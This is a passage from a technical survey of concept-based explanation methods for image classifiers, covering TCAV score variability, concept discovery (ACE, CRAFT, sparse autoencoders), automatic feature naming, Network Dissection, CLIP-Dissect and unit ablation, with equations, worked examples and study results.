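Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, object to the gradient itself. It describes the network close to one image, and they doubt that collecting such descriptions one image at a time can capture what a whole class has in common. Their method instead searches for a single small pattern $\delta$ that changes the network's label when subtracted from any of the class's images. The importance of unit $j$ is the average fall in its activation:

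$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_l(x_i)_j - f_l(x_i - \delta)_j\right].$$

The method combines the feature maps, weighted by importance, into one detector for the class. A concept scores highly if this detector's output clearly separates images of the concept from unrelated images.

On 100 ImageNet classes, the patterns cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 10%. To compare rankings of concepts, Wu and colleagues pasted image segments onto a blank image, most important concept first. Five concepts restored over 74% of the original accuracy in all three networks tested, and TCAV's ranking restored less. Such a pattern can change a network's prediction by disturbing fragile units that matter little for ordinary photographs. The researchers reduced this risk by requiring the pattern to keep working after added noise and small rotations. In a check on GoogLeNet, a small second network identified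 classes from the detector's output alone with 98% accuracy with this requirement, 89% without it, and 84% when averaged gradients supplied the weights.

### Scores that change between runs and layers

The zebra example also shows how fragile a score can be. Turning the concept vector by 11 degrees would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5 in one direction and raise it to 1 in the other. Using different random images can easily turn a vector that much. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another.

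Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild conditions, that the vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The score's variance, however, often stops falling as $N$ grows. If an image's sensitivity is close to zero, even a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign, which changes whether the image counts toward the score. They therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

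Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. They would use all the images to estimate one good vector and replace the yes-or-no votes with a smooth score,

$$\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An image with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. A very large $\alpha$ brings back the original score.

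The two recommendations, averaging over runs and using a smooth score, are closely related. If an image's sensitivity is normally distributed across runs with mean $S$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of positive votes over many runs approaches $\Phi(S/\sigma)$, which is the smooth score with $\alpha = 1/\sigma$. Schnoor and colleagues show that, for normally distributed vectors, one vector with a suitable $\alpha$ matches the mean of the multi-run score with no more variance. A user of standard TCAV software should therefore average over runs, while someone who can change the score needs only one vector. In both cases, the result reflects confidence in the sign of the effect and is a poor guide to its size.

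*FastCAV* (2025) makes repeated runs faster by computing the vector from average activations instead of training a linear classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau report an average speed-up of about 46 times for this kind of shortcut. ACE discovers concepts and ranks them by TCAV score. For its most salient concepts, the fast version scored 0.78 and the standard version 0.73.

Averaging does not help when layers give opposite results. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, and found a case where the concept "cross" raised a class score at one layer and lowered it at the next. They measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (the same direction at every layer). For 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50, the average was 0.87, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower.

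Disagreement between layers is expected because the steps between them are non-linear. Adding the stripes vector at one layer shifts the activations at the next by a different amount for each image, so no single vector at the next layer can have the same effect on every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for all inputs requires the mapping between the layers to be linear, except for a component that repeats with exactly the period of the concept vector. They consider that unlikely in a trained network and recommend testing several layers. If the results from those layers conflict, the test is inconclusive.

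He and colleagues instead merge the vectors from all layers into one, then translate it back into a vector for each layer. This makes the scores more uniform across layers, but their training directly penalises differences between those scores, so the uniformity is not evidence that the merged vector represents stripes any better. Another part of the training does, however, keep the merged vector close to the original vectors.

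### Concepts that share a direction

A vector labelled "stripes" may also represent something else. *FastCAV* reports that stripes scored higher than zigzags for ladybirds in GoogLeNet, and suggests that the stripes vector may have been responding to blades of grass.

Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem, which they call entanglement, by training networks on versions of Elements. In one version only triangles could be red, and the concept "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so the researchers think it probably did not use red. But perfect accuracy shows only that the network did not need red. Red could still have raised its score for the class, and recolouring the triangles would have shown whether it did.

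They test for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between concept vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When red and triangle always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar as vectors trained repeatedly for a single concept. A user can check whether the similarities fit what the concepts mean, since vectors for concepts with opposite meanings should not be similar. For convolutional networks, they also plot the size of the vector at each position in the image, because a vector trained on stripes that are always on the left may represent only stripes on the left.

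These tests changed the conclusion of a medical example. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and used 70 images per concept with 30 random sets. The TCAV scores looked convincing because many agreed across layers and the irregular signs scored highly for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But with random contrast images, the linear classifiers for medical signs were only 50–65% accurate. Contrast images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but then the vector for regular blood-vessel structures was most similar to the one for irregular structures, probably because both used the same contrast images. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. This also weakens the evidence from the retinopathy experiment, where the main check was agreement with medical knowledge.

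Part of the problem comes from using a linear classifier to find the direction. Suppose one unit responds to stripes plus brightness, and a second responds to brightness alone. Subtracting the second unit from the first best detects stripes, so the classifier's vector points along (1, −1). But adding stripes changes only the first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0). If a class score depended only on brightness, with gradient (0, 1), the measured sensitivity to stripes would be negative for every image and the TCAV score would be 0, as if stripes consistently lowered the class score, when they have no effect on it.

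Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore propose pattern-based vectors, which measure how each activation varies with the presence of the concept:

$$v_C \propto \frac{\mathrm{cov}[f_l(x), t]}{\mathrm{var}[t]},$$

where $t$ is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for images without it. This equals the difference between the two groups' mean activations, up to a constant factor. In the example with brightness it gives (1, 0), provided that the striped images are no brighter than the others on average.

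To test these vectors, the researchers generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as the wings or beak, with all other parts random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based vectors gave the maximum distance in all three networks, and the usual vectors did so in only one. This measure is lenient, because a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against its class, is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1. Stronger evidence comes from three datasets in which the researchers added a concept to images or removed it, and the pattern-based vectors were closer than the usual ones to the resulting change in activations.

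Pattern-based vectors do not separate concepts that occur together in the example images. If most striped pictures are also bright, the difference in means includes brightness. The 2026 reproducibility study recommends using images from a single class because spurious cues can enter the vector in the same way. Pahde and colleagues note that the usual vectors are still better than pattern-based ones for detecting concepts in an image.

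### Compound concepts

Images that show a white bag and long hair together may be hard to find, so a user might try adding the two separate concept vectors instead. This does not help, because for any image

$$\nabla h_k \cdot (v_{\text{bag}} + v_{\text{hair}}) = \nabla h_k \cdot v_{\text{bag}} + \nabla h_k \cdot v_{\text{hair}},$$

so the result is just the sum of the two separate effects.

Even a dedicated image set may not be enough. The contrast images should include people with only the bag and people with only long hair, because otherwise the linear classifier can succeed by detecting either one. But if the layer represents the bag and the hair as two independent directions, the boundary that best separates people with both from everyone else has a normal roughly along the sum of the two vectors. The new images therefore produce the same sum again, unless the layer represents the combination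 separately. A check that takes less work is to compute the sensitivity to long hair separately for class images with and without a white bag. If the effect of the hair depends on the bag, the two sets of sensitivities should differ.

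## Finding the concepts a class depends on

TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of. Several other methods find candidate concepts in the network's activations. Most of them return groups of similar image pieces, which Poeta and colleagues call an "unsupervised concept basis". A group may not match any concept a person would recognise, so somebody still has to look at the pieces and decide what they show.

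### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the best-known of these methods. The user supplies about 50 images of one class, and ACE cuts each image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times per image, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, because large segments tend to show objects and small ones tend to show parts or textures. Fifty images give roughly 7,250 segments in total.

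ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and records the activations at a late layer. The k-means algorithm sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the distances between their activations. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre, since the others are more likely to show something else. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks the candidates by TCAV score, using the segments as the concept images.

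Before the ranking, the method discards rare clusters. With 50 images, it keeps a cluster that has segments from more than 25 images, more than 50 segments from at least 13 images, or more than 100 segments in total. This is meant to keep asphalt, which appears in almost every photograph of a police van, and to drop grass that appears in only one.

The same rule can discard the kind of cue an auditor is looking for. In a sample of 50 of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs, about ten would carry the watermark, and the rule would keep the watermark only if each of those ten contributed more than ten segments. Auditors should therefore also check the discarded clusters.

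### Tests of ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3 for 100 ImageNet classes. Many results were unsurprising. For police vans, for example, the police logo mattered and the asphalt did not. For basketball, however, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and few people would have thought to test jerseys with TCAV. Of the 50 training images the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey.

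Thirty people then judged whether the clusters made sense. They picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They judged four segments from one cluster more meaningful than four random segments from the same class 95.6% of the time. They agreed less when asked to describe a cluster in one word, with 56% on average giving the most common word or a synonym.

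To test whether the network relied on the concepts, the researchers added them to 1,000 validation images, or removed them, in order of rank. Adding the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the images the network had classified correctly. The researchers compared this order with random and reversed orders, but that does not rule out that the top concepts had more effect simply because they covered more of each image.

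In a further test, segments of a class's top four concepts were pasted at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. So the network can recognize classes such as zebra from patches of skin, even when the patches do not form an animal.

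### Factorising the activations

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, although a segment can show both a stripe and an emergency light. *CRAFT* instead describes each image piece as a sum of concepts. It starts from images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their true labels, so the explanation also covers mistakes. It cuts these images into rectangular crops, which avoids the grey filling, and records each crop's activations at a late layer, averaged over positions. This gives an $n \times p$ table $A$, with a row for each of the $n$ crops and a column for each of the $p$ units.

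The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2 .$$

Each row of $W$ gives one concept's pattern of activations, and each row of $U$ gives the strength of every concept in one crop. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to the activations. The method therefore needs a layer with non-negative activations.

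As a small example, take three crops of an ambulance, at a layer with three units. The first crop shows a stripe, the second an emergency light, and the third shows both:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table on the far right is $W$, whose first row is the stripe and second row is the light. The last row of $U$ shows that the third crop contains the stripe at strength 2 and the light at strength 1. K-means would have to assign that crop to a single cluster. With two clusters, it would group the stripe crop with the light crop, because their activations are the closest.

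A person learns what a concept is by looking at the crops with the largest values in its column of $U$. The experiments used 25 concepts per class. Several factorisations may fit real activations equally well, so the result is not guaranteed to be unique, although it varied little between runs.

Late layers also tend to blend different concepts. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. To test this step, participants were shown a crop and asked whether it fitted better with crops from the original concept or the narrower one. Both machine-learning experts and other people chose the narrower one about 75% of the time. When participants had to pick the odd one out of five crops, the narrower concepts raised accuracy from 70% to 75% for 36 experts, which could be chance, and from 61% to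 67% for 37 others. These scores are much lower than ACE's 99%, but the odd crop always came from the same class as the other four, and the two studies used different images.

### Ranking concepts by varying them

CRAFT does not rank concepts by TCAV score, because gradients are noisy. It multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get a class score $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

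$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid m_j,\ j \ne i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the score varies when only $m_i$ changes, averaged over many settings of the other multipliers.

Suppose the ambulance score is the sum of the first and third activations. For the third crop in the example, this gives $Y = 4m_1 + 3m_2$. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 16 to 9, so the stripe's index is 0.64 and the light's is 0.36.

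The total Sobol index also works when either of two concepts is enough for a high score, as with the flashing light and the red cross, whereas removing one concept at a time does not. If $Y$ is the larger of $m_1$ and $m_2$, each concept has a total index of 0.6, because each affects $Y$ whenever the other is weak. However, a concept that lowers the ambulance score can have as high an index as one that raises it, so the user should also check the sign of each concept's effect.

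On more than 100,000 images, deleting concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of their TCAV scores, and adding them back raised it faster. This favours the Sobol ranking, but the test changes the same concept strengths used to compute the index. It also changes rebuilt activations rather than photographs, so it cannot measure the effect of any information the factorisation left out.

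### Whether the concepts help people

A more demanding test measures whether an explanation helps people predict the network's output on new images. In the benchmark used for CRAFT, participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then guessed its predictions for unseen images. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanation, so a score of 1 means the explanation did not help. The first task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, the second used leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify, and the third used two species of fox that the network often confused. Grad-CAM is a saliency method that combines gradients with the activations of a late layer.

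| Explanation shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, global concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with maps of each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the first task, CRAFT's users averaged about 94% accuracy, compared with 62% for people without an explanation. But much of its lead came from the maps that locate each concept in an individual image. The global concepts alone were only slightly better than Grad-CAM on that task, and no better than a plain gradient map on the leaves. For the foxes, people did worse with either concept method than with no explanation, which suggests that a list of plausible concepts can mislead users about a network's mistakes.

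### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work on finding concepts in vision models mostly uses sparse autoencoders. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that these have the same basic form as ACE and CRAFT: all three approximate the activations by a table of strengths times a table of concepts. ACE allows one concept per segment and CRAFT allows any non-negative mixture. A sparse autoencoder trains a small network to choose a few concepts, usually called features, from a large dictionary:

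$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

Here $a$ is a list of activations, $z$ holds the strengths of the features, $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to bring $\hat a$ close to $a$. The dictionary normally has more features than the layer has units, on the theory that networks store many concepts as overlapping patterns. Fel and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of four large vision models more accurately than older factorisations that used equally few concepts at a time.

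The autoencoder only describes activations, so the user still has to connect its features to a class. One way is to use a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space, as a concept vector and compute sensitivities as in TCAV. Another is to set a feature to zero and run the rest of the network.

More seriously, the features depend on the random numbers used to start training. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times on the same activations and paired up the most similar features from different runs. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.5. They interpret this as half of the concepts reappearing in another run, although the average could also be this low if every concept changed somewhat. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close match in another run.

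Their remedy was to build every feature from weighted averages of real activations, which seemed to make the results much more stable. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the runs with this remedy started from the same dictionary, so they agreed before training began. With different random starts in a small language model, the average distance between dictionaries fell to about 0.35 with the remedy and 0.17 without it. The original comparison was therefore unfair, though the remedy might still work better in vision models than it did there. For now, a user should train several autoencoders from different random starts and trust only the features that recur.

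Even a feature that recurs may not correspond to a single concept. The concept "striped belly" can split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, while concepts that usually occur together can merge into one feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for features that matched attributes people had labelled, allowing up to three features per attribute. They then used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird, or to remove one kind of object from a scene, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off.

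The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. In one common design, which keeps only the strongest features for each image, the match with the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A feature in a large dictionary could therefore correlate with an attribute across the dataset without responding to the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but they studied general-purpose image encoders, and the best size for a particular classifier may differ.

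They also found that trained and untrained autoencoders scored nearly the same on a popular measure of whether each feature has a single meaning. A user cannot rely on such a score to decide which features to keep.

### Naming features automatically

A person can name 25 clusters in an afternoon, but naming every feature of a sparse autoencoder by hand is impractical because there can be more than 100,000. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the usual solution is to collect the inputs that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) does this by showing the highest-scoring images to a model that accepts images and text.

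The resulting names always sound plausible, so they need a test. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid and has a captioning model describe every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for the squares of five images that strongly activate a feature, then proposes a name. It then uses the name to predict the activations in ten new images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

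Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one set-up reduced the average from 0.35 to about zero, so the names carry some information. But even with a correlation of 0.43, a linear prediction from the name accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in activation. A low score does not show whether the caption left out the relevant detail, the name is poor, or the feature mixes several concepts. Many of the names were also generic.

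Sixteen people did the same task for two features, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. This suggests that automatic names can be as good as human ones when the concept is clear, but two features are too few to show how often.

### Starting from names

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by starting with words. It prompts the language model GPT-4o for visual attributes of each class, such as "red shoulder patches" for the red-winged blackbird. A segmentation model that accepts text is then used to search for each attribute in images of the class. ConEx keeps an attribute if the model finds it in at least 15% of those images and its overlap with the object meets a 20% threshold. On a dataset of 200 bird species, this left 348 concepts.

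For each concept, ConEx averages the activations of 100 segments that show it and subtracts the average of 100 segments that show other concepts. In convolutional networks, it masks the surroundings at every layer instead of filling them with grey, which would create artificial edges. It then combines two maps for each image. One, $M_k$, shows where the network detects concept $k$. The other, $R_k^c$, shows how much the activations linked to that concept contribute to the score of class $c$. The global importance of the concept is the sum of their product over all positions, averaged over the images $D_c$ of the class:

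$$G_k^c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c}\sum_{i,j} M_{k,ij}(x)\,R^c_{k,ij}(x).$$

Because this adds up every position, a concept that fills much of the image has an advantage over a small one.

In tests that revealed concepts to ResNet-50 one at a time, ConEx scored 51.2, compared with 44.9 for ACE and 48.2 for MCD, a method that decomposes the activations. In tests that hid concepts instead, where lower scores are better, ConEx scored 8.7, ACE 10.8 and MCD 9.6. In a user study, 58 people saw a highlighted concept and looked for the matching explanation among five. They succeeded 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. ConEx has a built-in advantage in this study because all of its concepts began as short English descriptions.

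That is also ConEx's main weakness for exploration. GPT-4o proposes attributes from general knowledge of the class, without information about what the classifier has learned. It would probably not suggest a watermark for "horse", and even if it did, the watermark might fail the overlap test. The blue sky behind an ambulance would fail it too. ConEx is better at measuring which of an object's expected features matter than at finding spurious cues. An auditor worried about the background should use ACE or CRAFT, or add background terms to the list and drop the overlap test.

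### Choosing the settings and repairing poor concepts

There is no correct number of concepts. ACE and CRAFT use 25 per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, starts with 10 and lets the user change the number. Too few clusters combine different things, and too many produce duplicates. For example, ACE with 25 clusters returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores. Duplicates are easier to deal with because a person can merge them, but they can fill a top-five list and keep other concepts off it. It makes sense to try 10, 25 and 50 and see which concepts keep appearing.

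The layer also affects what the method finds. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a late layer of Inception-V3 as a compromise between textures and objects, so a user who suspects that colour matters should run the method on an earlier layer as well.

Poor segments cause another kind of error. ACE's segmentation relies on colour and position, so a white van under an overcast sky may share a segment with the sky. Enlarging a tiny segment also gives the network an unnaturally blurred input. CRAFT's crops look more natural, but a rectangle around an emergency light includes part of the roof, so the resulting concept may represent both the light and the roof. Text-guided segmentation gives cleaner outlines when the user already knows what to look for.

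A cluster can mix segments of different things if the network represents them similarly. This could happen with great white sharks, one of the classes on which Soilis ran ACE, because a small segment of grey skin can look much like a segment of grey water. If one cluster contains both, a high TCAV score does not show whether the network relies on the shark or its surroundings, which an auditor would want to know. Raising the number of clusters may separate them, as may CRAFT's second factorisation at an earlier layer. Otherwise, the user can sort the segments by hand into skin and water and compute a TCAV score for each. If the two concept vectors are almost identical, the layer does not separate skin and water well enough, and the user will have to recolour the water in real photographs and see whether the shark score changes.

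A clean cluster can still be given the wrong name. Somebody might call a group of ambulance segments "orange stripe" when the network responds to any sharp horizontal edge. To guard against this, two people should name the cluster independently, then collect new pictures of orange stripes, plain orange panels and stripes in other colours. If stripes of every colour raise the ambulance score equally and plain orange panels do not raise it, the concept should be called "stripe".

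## Finding what internal units respond to

The methods in the last section start with a class and look for the concepts behind it. A user can also start with a single unit inside the network and ask what it detects and which classes depend on it. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one filter, and its output for an image is a grid of activations. The user labels the unit with the concept it detects, such as "emergency light", and switches it off to measure how much accuracy falls for each class. Both steps need white-box access.

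### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each unit as a crude tool for outlining things in images and check what it outlines best. They run the network on Broden, an image collection in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts. For unit $k$ they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They then enlarge each activation grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. With $M_k(x)$ for the marked pixels in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

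$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each. The unit is then active on 50,000 of the 10 million pixels. If emergency lights cover 30,000 pixels and the unit is active on 20,000 of them, the score for "emergency light" is

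$$\frac{20{,}000}{50{,}000 + 30{,}000 - 20{,}000} = 0.33.$$

If vehicles cover 1.5 million pixels and the unit is active on 49,000 of them, the label "vehicle" scores only 0.03. Nearly all of the unit's activity falls on vehicles, but the unit is inactive on most of each vehicle, so "emergency light" is the better label.

The fixed threshold makes large concepts hard to detect. A unit that responded only to sky would still be active on only 0.5% of the pixels. If sky covered 20% of them, the unit's score could not exceed 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, and it would get no label. An auditor interested in sky should therefore let a larger share of the activations count.

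Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image patches that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. These percentages cover only the units that people could interpret, 194 of the 256 in the last layer.

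Another experiment compared single units with random mixtures of units. The researchers created the mixtures by applying a random rotation to the layer's activations, which loses no information. The method found 80% fewer distinct concepts in the mixtures. Single units are therefore much easier to interpret than random mixtures, although some other set of directions might be easier still.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human masks with a segmentation model and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. They studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected airplanes, although the training data had no such label. Its IoU was only 0.09, but thresholding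 its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still be a useful detector. The segmentation model's own average IoU on objects is only 23.4%, and its mistakes carry over into the labels given to units.

### Labels that combine concepts

A unit may respond to something that no single concept on the list describes. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore search for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search scores each concept alone and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with one more concept and again keeps the best ten, repeating this step until the formulas contain ten concepts.

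In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas. Part of that rise is automatic because a longer formula has more ways to fit the same images. A user should therefore score the final formula on images that the search did not use.

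Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Even the meaningful formulas can need interpretation. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

A search that keeps only ten formulas at each step can also miss the best formula. In an example adapted from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), there are six pixels, and the unit is active on the first three. "Water" covers pixels 1, 2 and 4, "blue" covers 1, 2, 5 and 6, and "boat" covers 1, 3, 5 and 6. A search that keeps one formula at a time starts with "water", which scores 0.5, and moves to "water AND blue", which scores 0.67. Adding "boat" in any way lowers the score, so the search stops.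 But "(boat AND NOT blue) OR water" scores 0.75. The search never finds it because "boat AND NOT blue" scores only 0.33 on its own.

La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring formula of a given length, in a similar time to the usual search. When the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best available. Even the best formula is only the one that overlaps most with the listed concepts, so it can be wrong if the list lacks the right concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) makes the list easier to extend by using a segmentation model that accepts any text, so a user can add a concept such as "vertical rails".

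### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do without masks. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers so that matching pairs get similar lists. The user supplies unlabelled images and a list of words, and the method has three steps:

1. Compute how well every image matches every word, according to CLIP.
2. Run the images through the classifier and record the unit's average activation on each.
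3. Choose the word whose matches best fit the unit's activations.

The measure of fit in the last step matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng compared several on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct label of each unit is the name of its class. Cosine similarity between the word's matches and the activations found the right name for 15.9% of the units. Their preferred measure found it for 95%. In simplified form, it is

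$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate unit $k$ most, $p(t \mid B_k)$ is the probability that word $t$ describes all of them, and $p(t)$ is the probability that it describes the top images of a typical unit. The second term penalises words that would fit almost any unit.

Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. With a list of 20,000 common English words, the labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. But the method averages over positions, so it works less well for small local patterns, and it is limited to subjects that CLIP handles well.

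It can also name things that appear in none of the user's images. Using a set of photographs that contained no dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 units that detect dog breeds. This is useful when suitable images are scarce, but the user needs new photographs to check the label.

### Removing units to see which classes need them

A label alone says nothing about a class, since a network can contain a reliable watermark detector and give it almost no weight in the score for "horse". To connect units to classes, Bau and colleagues set the activations of a group of units $U$ to zero, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure the fall in accuracy for class $c$:

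$$D_c(U) = \mathrm{acc}_c(f) - \mathrm{acc}_c(f_{-U}).$$

Here $f_{-U}$ is the network without those units, and $\mathrm{acc}_c$ is its accuracy at telling class $c$ from all other classes on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%.

The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results for larger groups.

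| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured these accuracies on separate ones, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images. Results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

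Overall accuracy can hide the damage that removing units does to one class. The network without its 20 ski-resort units had almost normal overall accuracy but could barely recognise a ski resort. This bears on an earlier finding, described in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. The finding had cast doubt on whether such units matter.

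If removing a unit lowers the classifier's accuracy on a class, the classifier relies on that unit to recognize the class. To conclude that it relies on snow, the user must also know that the unit responds to snow and little else. If the "snow" unit also responds to white walls or overcast skies, the fall in accuracy has several possible explanations, and the user would have to change the snow in real photographs to decide between them.

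The user should also remove the same number of randomly chosen units as a control. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) includes this check for groups of connected units in CLIP's image network. This network is a transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks above. Removing the groups the method had linked to concepts lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while random removal lowered it by 0.81.

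The units most active on a class's images may not be the ones the model needs to recognize that class, so this has to be tested by experiment. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in the deeper half of another transformer, removing the activation pattern most correlated with a class harmed recognition of other classes more than recognition of that class.

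### SemanticLens

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) combine labels for units and their effects on class scores in one searchable system. For each unit, they collect the images that activate it most, about 30 for ImageNet, and crop them to the relevant part. They pass the crops through a model such as CLIP and average the results to get one vector per unit. A user can type "watermark" and get the units whose vectors are closest to the word's vector. A separate technique traces each class score back through the layers and estimates how much every unit contributed to it.

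The researchers used this to audit the class "ox" in a ResNet-50. They listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. Some of the units that contributed to "ox" matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. The system also flags important units that match nothing on the list so that a person can inspect them, which partly makes up for the list's limited coverage. In each of 26 further classes, the network relied partly on spurious or background concepts.

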